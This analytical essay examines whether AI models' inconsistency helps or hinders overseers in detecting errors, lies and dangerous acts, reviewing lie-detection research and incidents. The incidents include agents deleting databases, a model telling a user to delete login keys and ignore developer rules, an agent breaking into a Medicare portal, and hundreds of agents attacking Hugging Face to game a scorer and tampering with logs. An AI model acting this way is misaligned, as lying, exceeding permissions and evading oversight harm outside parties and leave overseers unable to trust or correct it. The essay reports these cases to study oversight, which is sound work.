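Repeated errors are common in some models and much rarer in others. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) asked four small models factual questions three times each, and counted an error as repeated if at least two of the three wrong answers agreed. Repeated errors made up 59 to 77 percent of the errors of three models, depending on the questions, but only 16 to 30 percent of those of the fourth, Dream 7B. Whether an error repeats depends on the model as well as the question. Of the 347 questions that both Dream and another model, LLaDA 8B, got wrong, LLaDA repeated a wrong answer while Dream's answers varied on 181, and the reverse happened on only 17.

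Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that it is partly circular to define repeated errors by agreement and then show that agreement fails to detect them. When they measured variation in the wording and meaning of the full responses instead, repeated errors were still harder to detect in all 12 combinations of model and question set, but the gap was smaller.

They also found that correct answers vary. On one set of trivia questions, LLaDA's average disagreement score was 0.41 for questions it got wrong and 0.24 for questions it got right. In a random pair of one wrong and one correct answer, the wrong one would have the higher score only 61% of the time.

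Resampling has also done poorly on a much stronger model. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested GPT-5.4 on seven sets of tasks, including financial questions and handwritten cheques. Standard semantic entropy scored 0.48 to 0.62, little better than guessing. A score based on token probabilities across the same samples did better on every set, at 0.56 to 0.81.

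Some of the failure came from the grouping step. These researchers grouped answers by a numerical measure of similarity, and two financial summaries with different figures can look almost identical on such a measure. When they used the degree of similarity directly, without grouping the answers, the score rose from 0.49 to 0.75 on financial summaries and from 0.50 to 0.77 on cheques. The grouping had hidden useful variation in GPT-5.4's answers. On the other five sets, this change helped much less or not at all.

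### Changing the question

An error that recurs when a model is resampled may still change when overseers alter the question slightly. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, shuffled the options in multiple-choice medical questions. One question was about treating a pregnant woman for suspected Lyme disease. Llama3-8B changed its choice of drug with the order of the options, while a version trained to follow instructions always picked tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. Shuffling would have shown an overseer that the first model was unreliable on this question, but it would not have revealed the second model's error.

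Average accuracy does not reveal this kind of variation. Llama2-13B-Chat's accuracy on the medical questions was about 35 percent whatever the order, but its answer changed on about 60 percent of the questions. Some of its correct answers were therefore lucky, and Ganesh and colleagues argue that overseers should treat lucky answers as cautiously as wrong ones.

They also conclude that detectors based on uncertainty detect consistency rather than correctness. They tested four detectors on three sets of questions, averaging results across 16 models. Scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and between right and wrong answers in 6. The scores clearly track consistency more closely than correctness, but six significant results are too many to conclude that the detectors don't detect correctness at all. None of the six came from TruthfulQA,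 a set of questions about common misconceptions, where most of the models' errors were stable.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) proposes a more targeted test for repeated errors. The test changes individual keywords in the question and measures whether each change strengthens or weakens the model's preference for its answer. This can reveal that a wrong answer depends on a misleading word, even if the model gives that answer every time.

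### Training that removes the warning

Companies usually train a model to give the kind of answers people prefer, which can make its answers more uniform. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of a set of TruthfulQA questions. All ten had the same meaning for 1.0 percent of questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B, and for 28.5 percent with the version trained this way. Semantic entropy is zero for these questions, so it can't be used to separate the wrong answers from the right ones. Token probabilities still gave a weak signal, with a score of about 0.60.

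Raising the temperature did little to restore the variation. In a larger test, 40 percent of questions produced uniform answers at a temperature of 1 and 38 percent at 1.5. These figures depend heavily on how strictly one defines "the same meaning", and a different grouping method gave 79 percent instead of 40. The effect also depends on how a company trains its model. Tulu-3, which was trained with a different recipe, gave uniform answers to only 0.5 percent of questions. Liu counts right and wrong answers together, so the comparison shows that training can remove the variation, but not how many errors remained.

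The next table shows what overseers could lose, assuming they flag a question whenever the ten answers don't all agree. Steadiness is the chance that any one answer matches the model's usual answer to that question.

| Model | Steadiness when right | Steadiness when wrong | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady only when right | 99% | 50% | 10% | 99.9% |
| Erratic throughout | 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
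| Steady throughout | 99% | 99% | 10% | 10% |

If a model is equally consistent whether it is right or wrong, flagging its inconsistent answers does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An erratic model triggers false warnings on nearly every question it answers correctly, and a uniformly consistent model triggers almost no warnings even when it is wrong. Engineers could train an erratic model to be consistent without correcting any of its wrong answers. It would look more reliable, but overseers would catch a tenth of its errors instead of nearly all of them.

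Predictability of this kind gives overseers less information, which is an exception to the case for consistent agents. Some evidence also suggests that more consistent models aren't safer. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten leading models produce something, such as an example of a medical concept, and then judge whether their output met the original instructions. Models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more mistakes from a list validated by doctors, even after the researchers allowed for differences in medical knowledge.

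This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of making a model more consistent. It covers only ten models, and within any one model, consistency on a medical concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads would also score high for consistency and miss its own errors. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate this tendency from real consistency. Still, the result is a reason not to trust a model's review of its own work just because the two agree.

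Engineers can make a model's output repeatable and still use inconsistent answers as a warning of error. Setting the temperature to zero changes how the software picks tokens but not the model's probabilities. Overseers can therefore use the temperature-zero answer and check it against samples drawn at a higher temperature, as Manakul et al. and Tan et al. did. Training a model to answer consistently is riskier because it changes the probabilities.

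Training could make inconsistency a stronger warning of error. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that, on one set of questions, about 12 percent of a small Llama model's hallucinations were identical across ten runs. The paper proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain. Common measures of consistency wouldn't show whether this had worked. For example, Rabanser and colleagues' outcome consistency depends only on success or failure, so a model that gives the same wrong answer five times and one that gives five different wrong answers both get a perfect score. Overseers have to compare the answers themselves to tell the two models apart.

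## Whether inconsistency reveals a lie

If a model gives contradictory answers, at least one is wrong, but the model may not have lied. A lie contradicts what the speaker believes, so overseers also need evidence of what the model believed when it answered. That evidence is hard to get from a model whose answers vary.

### What counts as a belief

A false statement isn't a lie if the speaker believes it, and a true one can be deceptive if the speaker doesn't. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) gives the example of two people who both argue that the Earth is flat. One believes the claim and is honest, while the other knows it is false and is deceptive.

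Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs in the human sense. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this dispute by defining belief through behaviour. A model's belief is the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. A statement that contradicts this belief counts as a lie. The benchmark uses situations where a false statement could plausibly mislead someone, such as writing a press statement, but it doesn't separately test whether the model intends to mislead.

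MASK has 1,500 such situations, each built around a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. The test has three steps:

1. The researchers give the model a reason to state something false, without telling it to lie.
2. Separately, they ask it about the same fact three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no facts, they add two questions about related details.
3. Another language model works out which position each reply takes, and a program compares the positions.

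If a model's neutral answers contradict each other, Ren and colleagues record it as having no belief about the fact and don't count its statement under pressure as a lie.

This method counts a contradiction between a model's neutral and pressured answers as a lie only if the neutral answers agree with each other. Without this rule, it would count guesses as lies. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions at random. Its pressured answer would contradict a single neutral answer half the time. Three neutral answers would all agree only a quarter of the time, so requiring them to agree cuts false accusations to 12.5 percent. Requiring five matching answers cuts them to about 3 percent. The method therefore can't detect a lie unless the model steadily expresses a belief that the lie contradicts.

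As a result, an erratic model can appear unusually honest. Of the models in the full results, the very small Llama 3.2 1B lied least, in 13.1 percent of situations. But it was clearly honest in only 13.9 percent, and in the other 73 percent it evaded the question, refused to answer or had no belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6 percent of situations and was honest in 47.6 percent. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are no guide to how current models behave.

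Lying also varies between runs. Ren and colleagues repeated each pressured question ten times and counted the questions on which a model lied at least once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on 42.1 percent of them. The figure would have been about 95 percent if the model had had the same 26.6 percent chance of lying on every question, so some questions prompted lies much more often than others. On the questions where it lied at least once, it lied in roughly 63 percent of runs on average. A single run would therefore miss some of the questions on which this model lies.

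A harder problem is that a model's belief may change with the situation. A model playing a company spokesperson might, in some sense, adopt the spokesperson's view. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a statement as a lie only if the model knows, in the context where it speaks, that the statement is false. By their account, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, require only that the model hold the contrary belief in some context. MASK measures belief outside the pressured conversation, so it could count sincere role-play as lying. To check, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o follow-up questions designed to take it out of its role. The model's reports of whether it had lied matched their labels in 83.6 percent of cases.

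### Contradictions that aren't lies

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that inconsistent answers are easily mistaken for lies. They collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings, some of them from MASK, by asking models questions neutrally and then under pressure. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information about each case, about a quarter changed.

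The problem was worst in tests of sycophancy, where a user suggests a wrong answer and the model may agree to please them. Adding a suggestion sometimes changed the model's answer at random, towards the user's view or away from it. The original labels counted every change towards the user's view as sycophancy, including the random ones.

Overseers can avoid this mistake by comparing how often each answer occurs with and without pressure. Suppose a steady model answers "yes" in four neutral runs and "no" in four pressured ones. If pressure made no difference, a split this complete would occur only about 3 times in 100. An erratic model might instead answer "yes" in 60 percent of neutral runs and 40 percent of pressured ones. Overseers would then need almost 100 runs of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. Even then, they would know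 only that pressure changes the answers, not whether the model is lying.

A simpler consistency test is to ask the same question repeatedly under the same conditions and take varying answers as a sign of lying. The table gives an example of each possible case.

| | Steady answers | Varying answers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | An agent correctly reports in every run that its code failed a test. The consistency test clears it. | A model that doesn't know when a treaty was signed gives three different years. The consistency test wrongly accuses it. |
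| Lying | A model that knows the user's gender denies knowing it every time. The consistency test wrongly clears it. | A model selling a phone hides the poor battery life from one buyer and admits it to the next. The consistency test catches it. |

Resampling also misses errors that a model repeats every time. Unlike a model that is consistently mistaken, one that is consistently lying may change its answer when the reason to lie is gone. MASK relies on this change to detect lies. If the model also lies when it isn't under pressure, MASK will fail because it will record the lie as the model's belief.

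Some contradictions come from a model's lack of insight into its own behaviour. Hopkins and colleagues showed models multiple-choice examples in which the starred option was always right, then put a star next to one option in a new question. Models sometimes chose a wrong starred option and then gave a scientific-sounding reason that didn't mention the star. That reason doesn't explain how the model chose, but the model may not have known the real cause. If so, it was confused rather than lying, however often it repeated the explanation.

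### Unrelated questions and internal values

Other methods detect lies by their side effects rather than by contradictions. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked a model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie. Some concerned lying or simple facts, and others were nonsense, such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?" After each answer, they reset the conversation to just after the suspected lie, so one answer couldn't influence the next. They then used a simple classifier, trained on true and false answers from GPT-3.5, to estimate whether the model had lied based on the pattern of its replies.

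On new topics, the detector ranked a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer more than 99% of the time. This fell to 76% in role-plays where the model had a reason to lie but was not told to. When the model agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, the figure was 42%, which is worse than guessing.

When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answers with wrong ones, the detector's estimated probability of a lie stayed low, so it wasn't simply reacting to false statements. This suggests that it might not flag honest mistakes as lies, although a model that is confused about a question may behave differently from one whose answer someone else has changed.

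The detector's estimates closely tracked how likely the model was to lie in its next answers, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.96. The detector therefore measured a tendency to lie rather than one particular lie. It could flag a model that was only about to lie, and miss one that had lied but would be truthful from then on. The method also requires lying to change later answers in a similar way from one conversation to the next, which is a kind of predictability.

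Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can train a probe to detect lying. A probe can work even when the model doesn't contradict itself, but it can also respond to things other than lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer as characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. They tested eight existing probes on 8,916 replies, and many failed to flag falsehoods reliably, particularly when separating correct from incorrect answers by the same character.

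### Liars' Bench and its successor

Liars' Bench, released in 2025, is a collection of model replies labelled honest or lying. In one part, models judge whether statements are true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply in that part counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question that it otherwise answers correctly. Cooney and colleagues report that both the unrelated-questions method and probes performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

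Cooney and colleagues at the AI Security Institute doubted some of the labels in Liars' Bench, which includes models that researchers trained to lie. Such a model may have learned to produce certain sentences without believing anything different. One was supposed to secretly believe that the user was male, but on new tasks where the user's gender mattered, it assumed this only 49 percent of the time. If a model doesn't act on a belief consistently, its denial of that belief may not be a lie.

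The researchers therefore trained 13 models and looked for signs of the hidden beliefs elsewhere in their behaviour. One model believed the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. But when it translated a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used feminine forms such as "je suis allée". The newer of the two base models they used acted on its belief about gender in 78 percent of new test cases. The researchers had to drop a planned 14th model because it didn't lie consistently enough to provide training data for the detectors, so even research on lie detection depends on consistent behaviour.

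The next table compares the detectors' median balanced accuracy on these models with that on the same base models when a prompt made them lie. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Apollo probe, from an earlier study | 0.85 | 0.52 |
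| Probe read while the model answers "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

A fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro reading the model's written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. But this detector had an advantage, because the researchers had kept only runs in which the reasoning clearly revealed the model's belief.

They set the threshold for each detector in the table to flag 1 percent of ordinary replies. If the false alarm rate had stayed at 1 percent on the trained models, a balanced accuracy of 0.65 would mean that the best of the three caught about 31 percent of lies, and 0.52 would mean about 5 percent. Thresholds are also easy to get wrong. The study that introduced the Apollo probe reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of lies at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Cooney and colleagues found an error in how the study's code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure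 to 73.2 percent.

No separate false alarm rate appears to be available for honest but confused models. The honest replies in the tests of trained models mostly answered simple control questions, such as whether the model knew the user's age. A model that doesn't know the answer can say so every time. Overseers would learn more from testing models that contradict themselves because they are unsure, since these are the honest models that a consistency test wrongly flags as lying.

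Training a detector on more examples hasn't solved the problem either. Hopkins and colleagues trained models to recognise their own lies. The probability of ranking a lie above an honest reply rose from 0.60 to 0.95 for the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 for other kinds.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. They think detectors may still be useful alongside other audits, where a moderate signal of misbehaviour can help even if it isn't specific to lying.

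### Coherence mistaken for honesty

People and models often judge honesty by whether a story holds together. To test this kind of judgement, Velutharambath and colleagues asked people to write persuasive arguments about factual claims and to report what they believed. A text counted as deceptive if it argued against its writer's belief. For example, one participant who believed that camels store water in their humps wrote a fluent and accurate explanation of why they don't.

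The researchers asked several language models whether each text's author was being deceptive, and told them to put the author's intention ahead of factual accuracy. With simple instructions, the models tended to call the texts truthful. On the English and German texts written for the study, the best scores were mostly between 0.53 and 0.57, compared with about 0.50 for random answers. The larger GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B weren't substantially better than smaller models.

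Velutharambath and colleagues then grouped the explanations that one small model, Mistral-7B, gave for its mistakes on these and other collections of human writing. "Consistency and Coherence" was one of the three most common groups of reasons for judging a deceptive text honest, along with an honest tone and the expression of emotion. In one collection, Mistral-7B also made the opposite mistake and flagged many honest texts as deceptive because it found contradictions in them.

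A judge who treats inconsistency as a sign of lying can clear a coherent liar and accuse an honest writer whose argument is muddled. More detailed instructions, including to look for internal contradictions, didn't help GPT-4o-mini on the texts written for the study. The researchers suggest that coherence makes writing more persuasive whether or not the author is sincere, so a liar and a debater may write in the same way.

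These results are only indirect evidence about AI agents. The texts were written by people who had little at stake in deceiving anyone, and the models are now old. Mistral-7B's explanations may not reflect how it actually reached its verdicts. Each text was also a single argument, and a liar may find it easier to stay coherent in one argument than under long questioning.

### Whether questioning wears a lie down

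Psychologists who study deception have long argued that lying takes more effort than telling the truth. An honest witness can answer each new question from memory, but a liar has to invent an answer that fits everything said so far. Twenty statements form 190 pairs, any of which could contain a contradiction.

Suppose a liar has a 5 percent chance of contradicting itself with each answer, and an honest speaker has a 0.5 percent chance. After 20 questions, the chance of at least one contradiction is 64 percent for the liar and 10 percent for the honest speaker, so questioning distinguishes them fairly well. But if the honest speaker is a model so erratic that it also contradicts itself 5 percent of the time, its record will look the same as the liar's. Asking more questions helps only if the honest model contradicts itself less often than the lying one.

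When overseers ask many questions, they should count slips rather than look for a single one, because even the steady honest speaker has a 39 percent chance of slipping at least once in 100 questions. Over those 100 questions, overseers would expect about five slips from the liar, while the honest speaker averages one every 200 questions.

The argument about effort is weaker for a language model, because the model receives the whole conversation as input each time it writes. It doesn't have to remember its story, although it still has to work out answers that fit. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 repeated its lies in more than 80 percent of follow-up questions without being told to, and never admitted lying when asked. This shows that a consistent story within one conversation is poor evidence of a model's honesty, but the questioning wasn't long enough to show how many linked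 questions a lie would survive.

Separate conversations make it somewhat harder for a model to keep a lie consistent, because it can't read what it said in the others. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) examines models that hold back or misstate facts on censored topics. In its tests, 37.6 percent of DeepSeek-R1's ordinary chat replies contained lies. When the prompt included a few examples, this fell to 13.1 percent, and the share of the relevant facts the model mentioned rose from 14.8 to 74.4 percent. Changing the prompt therefore avoided most of the replies with lies, but about a third remained.

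This advantage shrinks if an agent keeps notes from one run to the next, since it can reread its earlier statements. Overseers who compare answers across runs need to know which records the agent could see in each. Agreement between two runs is much weaker evidence if the agent could read its answers from the first during the second.

Overseers can also use an agent's own record to help work out what it knew. Suppose a coding agent receives a message that three tests failed and then reports that all of them passed. The agent had the correct information but may have overlooked it. To check, overseers can make ten copies of the conversation up to the point just before the report and ask neutrally in each one how many tests failed. If the agent answers "three" in all ten but still reports success whenever it writes to the user, it is unlikely to have overlooked the failures. If its answers vary,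 the overseers can't tell whether it lied or misread the results.

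## Whether erratic behaviour hides dangerous acts

When an agent deletes a company's database, overseers want to know, as they do with false statements, whether it made a mistake or has a disposition that will lead to more harm. Premise 4, that erratic behaviour provides innocent explanations for dangerous acts, depends on how often harmless agents do the same things.

### The deleted database

Suppose an agent deletes a database that it was only supposed to read. Before this happened, overseers thought there was a 1 percent chance that the agent was dangerous. They believe that a dangerous agent would delete the database once in 100 runs, and that a harmless but erratic one would do so by mistake once in 1,000 runs. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the deletion counts as evidence:

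likelihood ratio = probability of the act if the agent is dangerous / probability of the act if it is harmless

Here the ratio is 0.01 / 0.001, or 10. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio. Odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 99, so the probability that the agent is dangerous rises from 1 percent to 10/109, or about 9 percent. If harmless agents deleted databases only once in 100,000 runs and the dangerous agent behaved as before, the ratio would be 1,000 and the probability would rise to 91 percent.

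| Harmless agents delete a database once in | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger after one deletion | After two deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 runs | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 runs | 10 | 9% | 50% |
| 10,000 runs | 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 100,000 runs | 1,000 | 91% | 99.99% |

The last column assumes the two deletions are independent. If a faulty clean-up script caused both, the second adds no new evidence. Waiting for a second deletion also means losing another database.

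In practice, overseers don't know either rate. They can estimate the rate for harmless agents from agents they have good reason to trust, but they would need about 300,000 runs without a deletion to be 95 percent confident that it is below 1 in 100,000. They have to guess the rate for dangerous agents because they have no collection of known dangerous agents to test.

They can learn more from the details of the act. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents on two scales: how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and what it did to avoid detection or hide the evidence. Suppose dangerous agents write a false log entry after half of their deletions, while harmless ones do so after only one in 50. A false entry then multiplies the ratio of 10 by 25, and the probability that the agent is dangerous rises from 9 to 72 percent. If the entry is accurate, the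 probability falls to about 5 percent. An agent is less likely to cover up a deletion by accident than to delete the wrong thing by accident.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

To estimate how often harmless agents make a particular mistake, overseers have to decide which past mistakes were harmless. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how such judgements went wrong at NASA. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets had let hot gas escape.

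Engineers had first found heat damage to one of these rings after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied it, judged the risk acceptable and continued flying. When later flights came back with more damage, the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted, and the range they considered normal grew. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. In her account, the people involved weren't knowingly breaking safety rules, and each decision seemed reasonable given the previous one.

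Variation made the danger harder to see. A flight with damage was often followed by flights without any, so the warning signs seemed mixed. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that managers debating the launch had compared temperatures only for the flights with damage, which showed no clear pattern. Including the undamaged flights made the pattern obvious. Rings had suffered heat damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above and on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, and Challenger took off on a much colder morning than any of these.

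Overseers of AI agents could make the same two errors. Suppose they see nine database deletions in 9,000 runs and excuse each one without finding its cause. They will conclude that harmless agents delete a database about once in 1,000 runs, so the tenth deletion will have a likelihood ratio of only 10. If a dangerous agent caused some of the first nine, its own acts will have made the next one look normal. Overseers can avoid this by counting a mistake as harmless only after confirming its cause. They should also record runs without mistakes, because those may show that the deletions happen only under certain conditions.

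In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger TheZvi similarly warns against fixing one incident after another without looking for the underlying problem. Even if each fix works, a long list of incidents can be evidence of a tendency that none of the fixes addressed.

### The mishaps in Anthropic's log

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning the agent was trying to help but took more initiative than the user wanted.

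Anthropic gives four explanations for an agent's dangerous actions. The agent may have been overeager, made an honest mistake about what an action would affect, followed instructions that an attacker planted in something it read, or pursued a goal of its own. Anthropic says it doesn't currently see the last of these in practice. Any of the four could explain why an agent used a password it happened to find. Overeager actions are particularly hard to recognise because they involve no hostile reasoning and look like sensible ways to solve the user's problem.

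Overseers can decide whether to block an action without knowing the reason for it, but they need the reason to decide what to do afterwards. A clearer instruction will prevent a misunderstanding, but it won't remove a hidden goal. In the case of the deleted branches, they could give the same agent the original request many times, and then a version that explicitly limits the clean-up to the user's own computer. If the deletions on the server stop, the agent probably misread the original request. If the agent usually responds to an instruction in the same way, a few runs of each version would be enough.

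Anthropic's explanation, that the agent was overeager, is plausible for each incident because the user had asked for something close to what the agent did. But Anthropic's published account leaves out the evidence that excluded the other explanations. Overeagerness is also different from random error. An agent that regularly exceeds its instructions has a dangerous disposition even if it means well, which is a reason to expect more incidents.

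### Hostile instructions to a repetitive user

OpenAI's March 2026 description of its monitoring of internal coding agents included a transcript in which an automated user asked a model for the time hundreds of times. The model eventually began sending the user instructions, including one to delete the folder containing its login keys without asking for permission. In another message, it claimed the user was angry and wanted it to ignore its developer's rules.

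OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt to take control of the user. Several readers disagreed. One thought the model was acting like an angry person and wanted the messages to stop. Another thought the model had correctly worked out that the user was a simpler program and was trying to manipulate that program.

An OpenAI researcher replied that deleting login keys probably would not stop the messages. He thought the model was probably repeating material from training in which it had learned to resist such manipulation. A reader answered that deleting the keys could work if the messages came from another computer that needed the keys to connect.

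This is a reasonable way to argue about intent, because instructions that would achieve an obvious aim are stronger evidence of purpose than ones that would achieve nothing. But people can usually imagine some circumstances in which a strange action would have made sense. The likelihood ratio is also unknown, because little is known about how a harmless model behaves after hundreds of identical questions.

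An experiment might settle the disagreement, which the transcript alone can't. One reader suspected that the model would have ended the conversation if it had been able to. OpenAI could recreate the situation many times in a closed test environment and give the model a way to end the conversation in half of the runs. If the hostile instructions almost disappeared in those runs, that would suggest it had been trying to leave. If they continued at the same rate, confusion would be more likely.

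### The Medicare portal

In a test on 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), OpenAI had an agent running an unreleased model research public spending on medicine. The agent sought data from a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent broke in after the portal refused it access to some information. OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The company says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

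Agents often try again after a refusal, since passwords expire and websites fail. Suppose 5 percent of harmless runs include a second attempt by a different route, as does every run that leads to a break-in. The likelihood ratio is then 20, so if one run in a million leads to a break-in, a run with a second attempt has only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being one of them. OpenAI later found the breach in a review of billions of runs. At these rates, flagging every second attempt, as Arora recommends, would have selected about 50 million runs in every billion, so overseers would also have to consider what the agent did before and after the attempt.

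In this case, the agent's earlier steps, together with the break-in, show that it sought restricted data in two places. Soon after the disclosure, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that contacts with three other websites appeared to be "entirely normal". One of them belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. But Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government documents released in November 2026, reports that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Institute before it turned to the Medicare portal. A failed attempt can easily pass as routine when investigators look only for stolen data.

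OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the breach was accidental and "not super-sophisticated". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed that the breach might not have been discovered if OpenAI hadn't emailed the agency responsible. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reported that OpenAI also said its models "took actions we did not intend".

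These statements cover the company's intentions but not whether the agent understood that it didn't have permission. The refusals suggest that it had enough information to understand this, but the public accounts describe its actions, not its reasoning. The accounts give no sign of an aim beyond the research task, since the agent was looking for the kind of data it had been asked to find.

It is also unclear whether noise hid the breach. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security company Embroidery, says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that OpenAI "had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this". A monitor may have seen the agent's attempts and treated them as routine, which would support premise 4, or nobody may have been checking the logs at the time.

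### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

Investigators learned much more about the agents that attacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026 because they could read the agents' reasoning. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

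The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, so the target, rather than the attack itself, showed that something was wrong. The agents had permission to attack only the software in their own tasks, but about 700 of them worked together against Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway.

METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. About 60 percent were classified as mainly trying to learn about the scorer, the program they expected to mark their work, and about 30 percent as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. METR had no time to check these labels in detail and warns that the two motives were often hard to separate. The agents believed that the scorer would reject answers they had obtained in the wrong way. METR understands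 that OpenAI wasn't checking for this, so agents could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out.

The agents' reasoning makes it very unlikely that they mistakenly thought they had permission. Agents often acknowledged that Hugging Face was outside their task, and METR found no case in which an agent decided that the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent admitted that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Another recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did.

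The attack is also hard to explain as an accident because so many agents joined. Of the 533 agents that had been active on their shared message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent took part. If only one in 1,000 had joined, OpenAI could more easily have dismissed it as a freak error. The agents were reading one another's messages and encouraging one another, so their decisions weren't independent. Still, behaviour this consistent shows how such agents tend to act in that situation.

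Single episodes could make the agents look unusually careful. In one, an agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent, which had probably taken part in the attack, objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea.

Arora told The Indian Express that none of the agents looked suspicious individually and that the danger was visible only in the group as a whole. The transcripts don't support this for an overseer who can read an agent's reasoning, since many agents wrote that they were exceeding their task. Arora also said that about one in five had tried to tamper with their activity records, but METR found that at least 20 percent had expressed a clear interest in tampering and that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained altered entries, all of them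 small tests.

Most of the attempts at concealment were meant to fool the scorer or get past automatic security checks. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people. In the clearest examples, agents gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious changes they submitted to Hugging Face.

The investigators could not establish how far these motives extended. To read the transcripts, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the attacking agents. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also couldn't question the unreleased model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Their agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern,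 how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should cover the last two of these and could take weeks or months.

The evidence indicates that these agents would knowingly break rules, and harm an outside company, to get a better score. It doesn't show whether any of them had a goal beyond the test.

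### When mistakes give an agent away

A critic of premise 4 could point out that an erratic agent with a harmful aim also makes mistakes, which may expose it. An earlier METR assessment provides some evidence for this. According to secureainow's summary in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, the assessment found that agents lacked the judgement and reliability to keep an unauthorised operation going under serious investigation.

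Agents also behaved clumsily before the Hugging Face attack. METR reports that on 4 July the volume of agents' activity on a shared OpenAI system caused an outage, which led to a security investigation the next day. OpenAI paused some tests, fixed the weakness the agents had been exploiting and replaced the system with a fresh copy, which erased the messages they had left there. It approved new tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had again found ways to communicate without permission. The outage had exposed one weakness, but fixing it didn't change the agents' tendency to look for others.

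A mistake helps identify a dangerous agent only if harmless agents rarely make it. If both kinds crash or enter the wrong file name about equally often, these errors have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and don't help tell the two apart. A failed login to the payroll system by an agent assigned to change a website's fonts is much stronger evidence, because a harmless agent has no reason to try to log in there.

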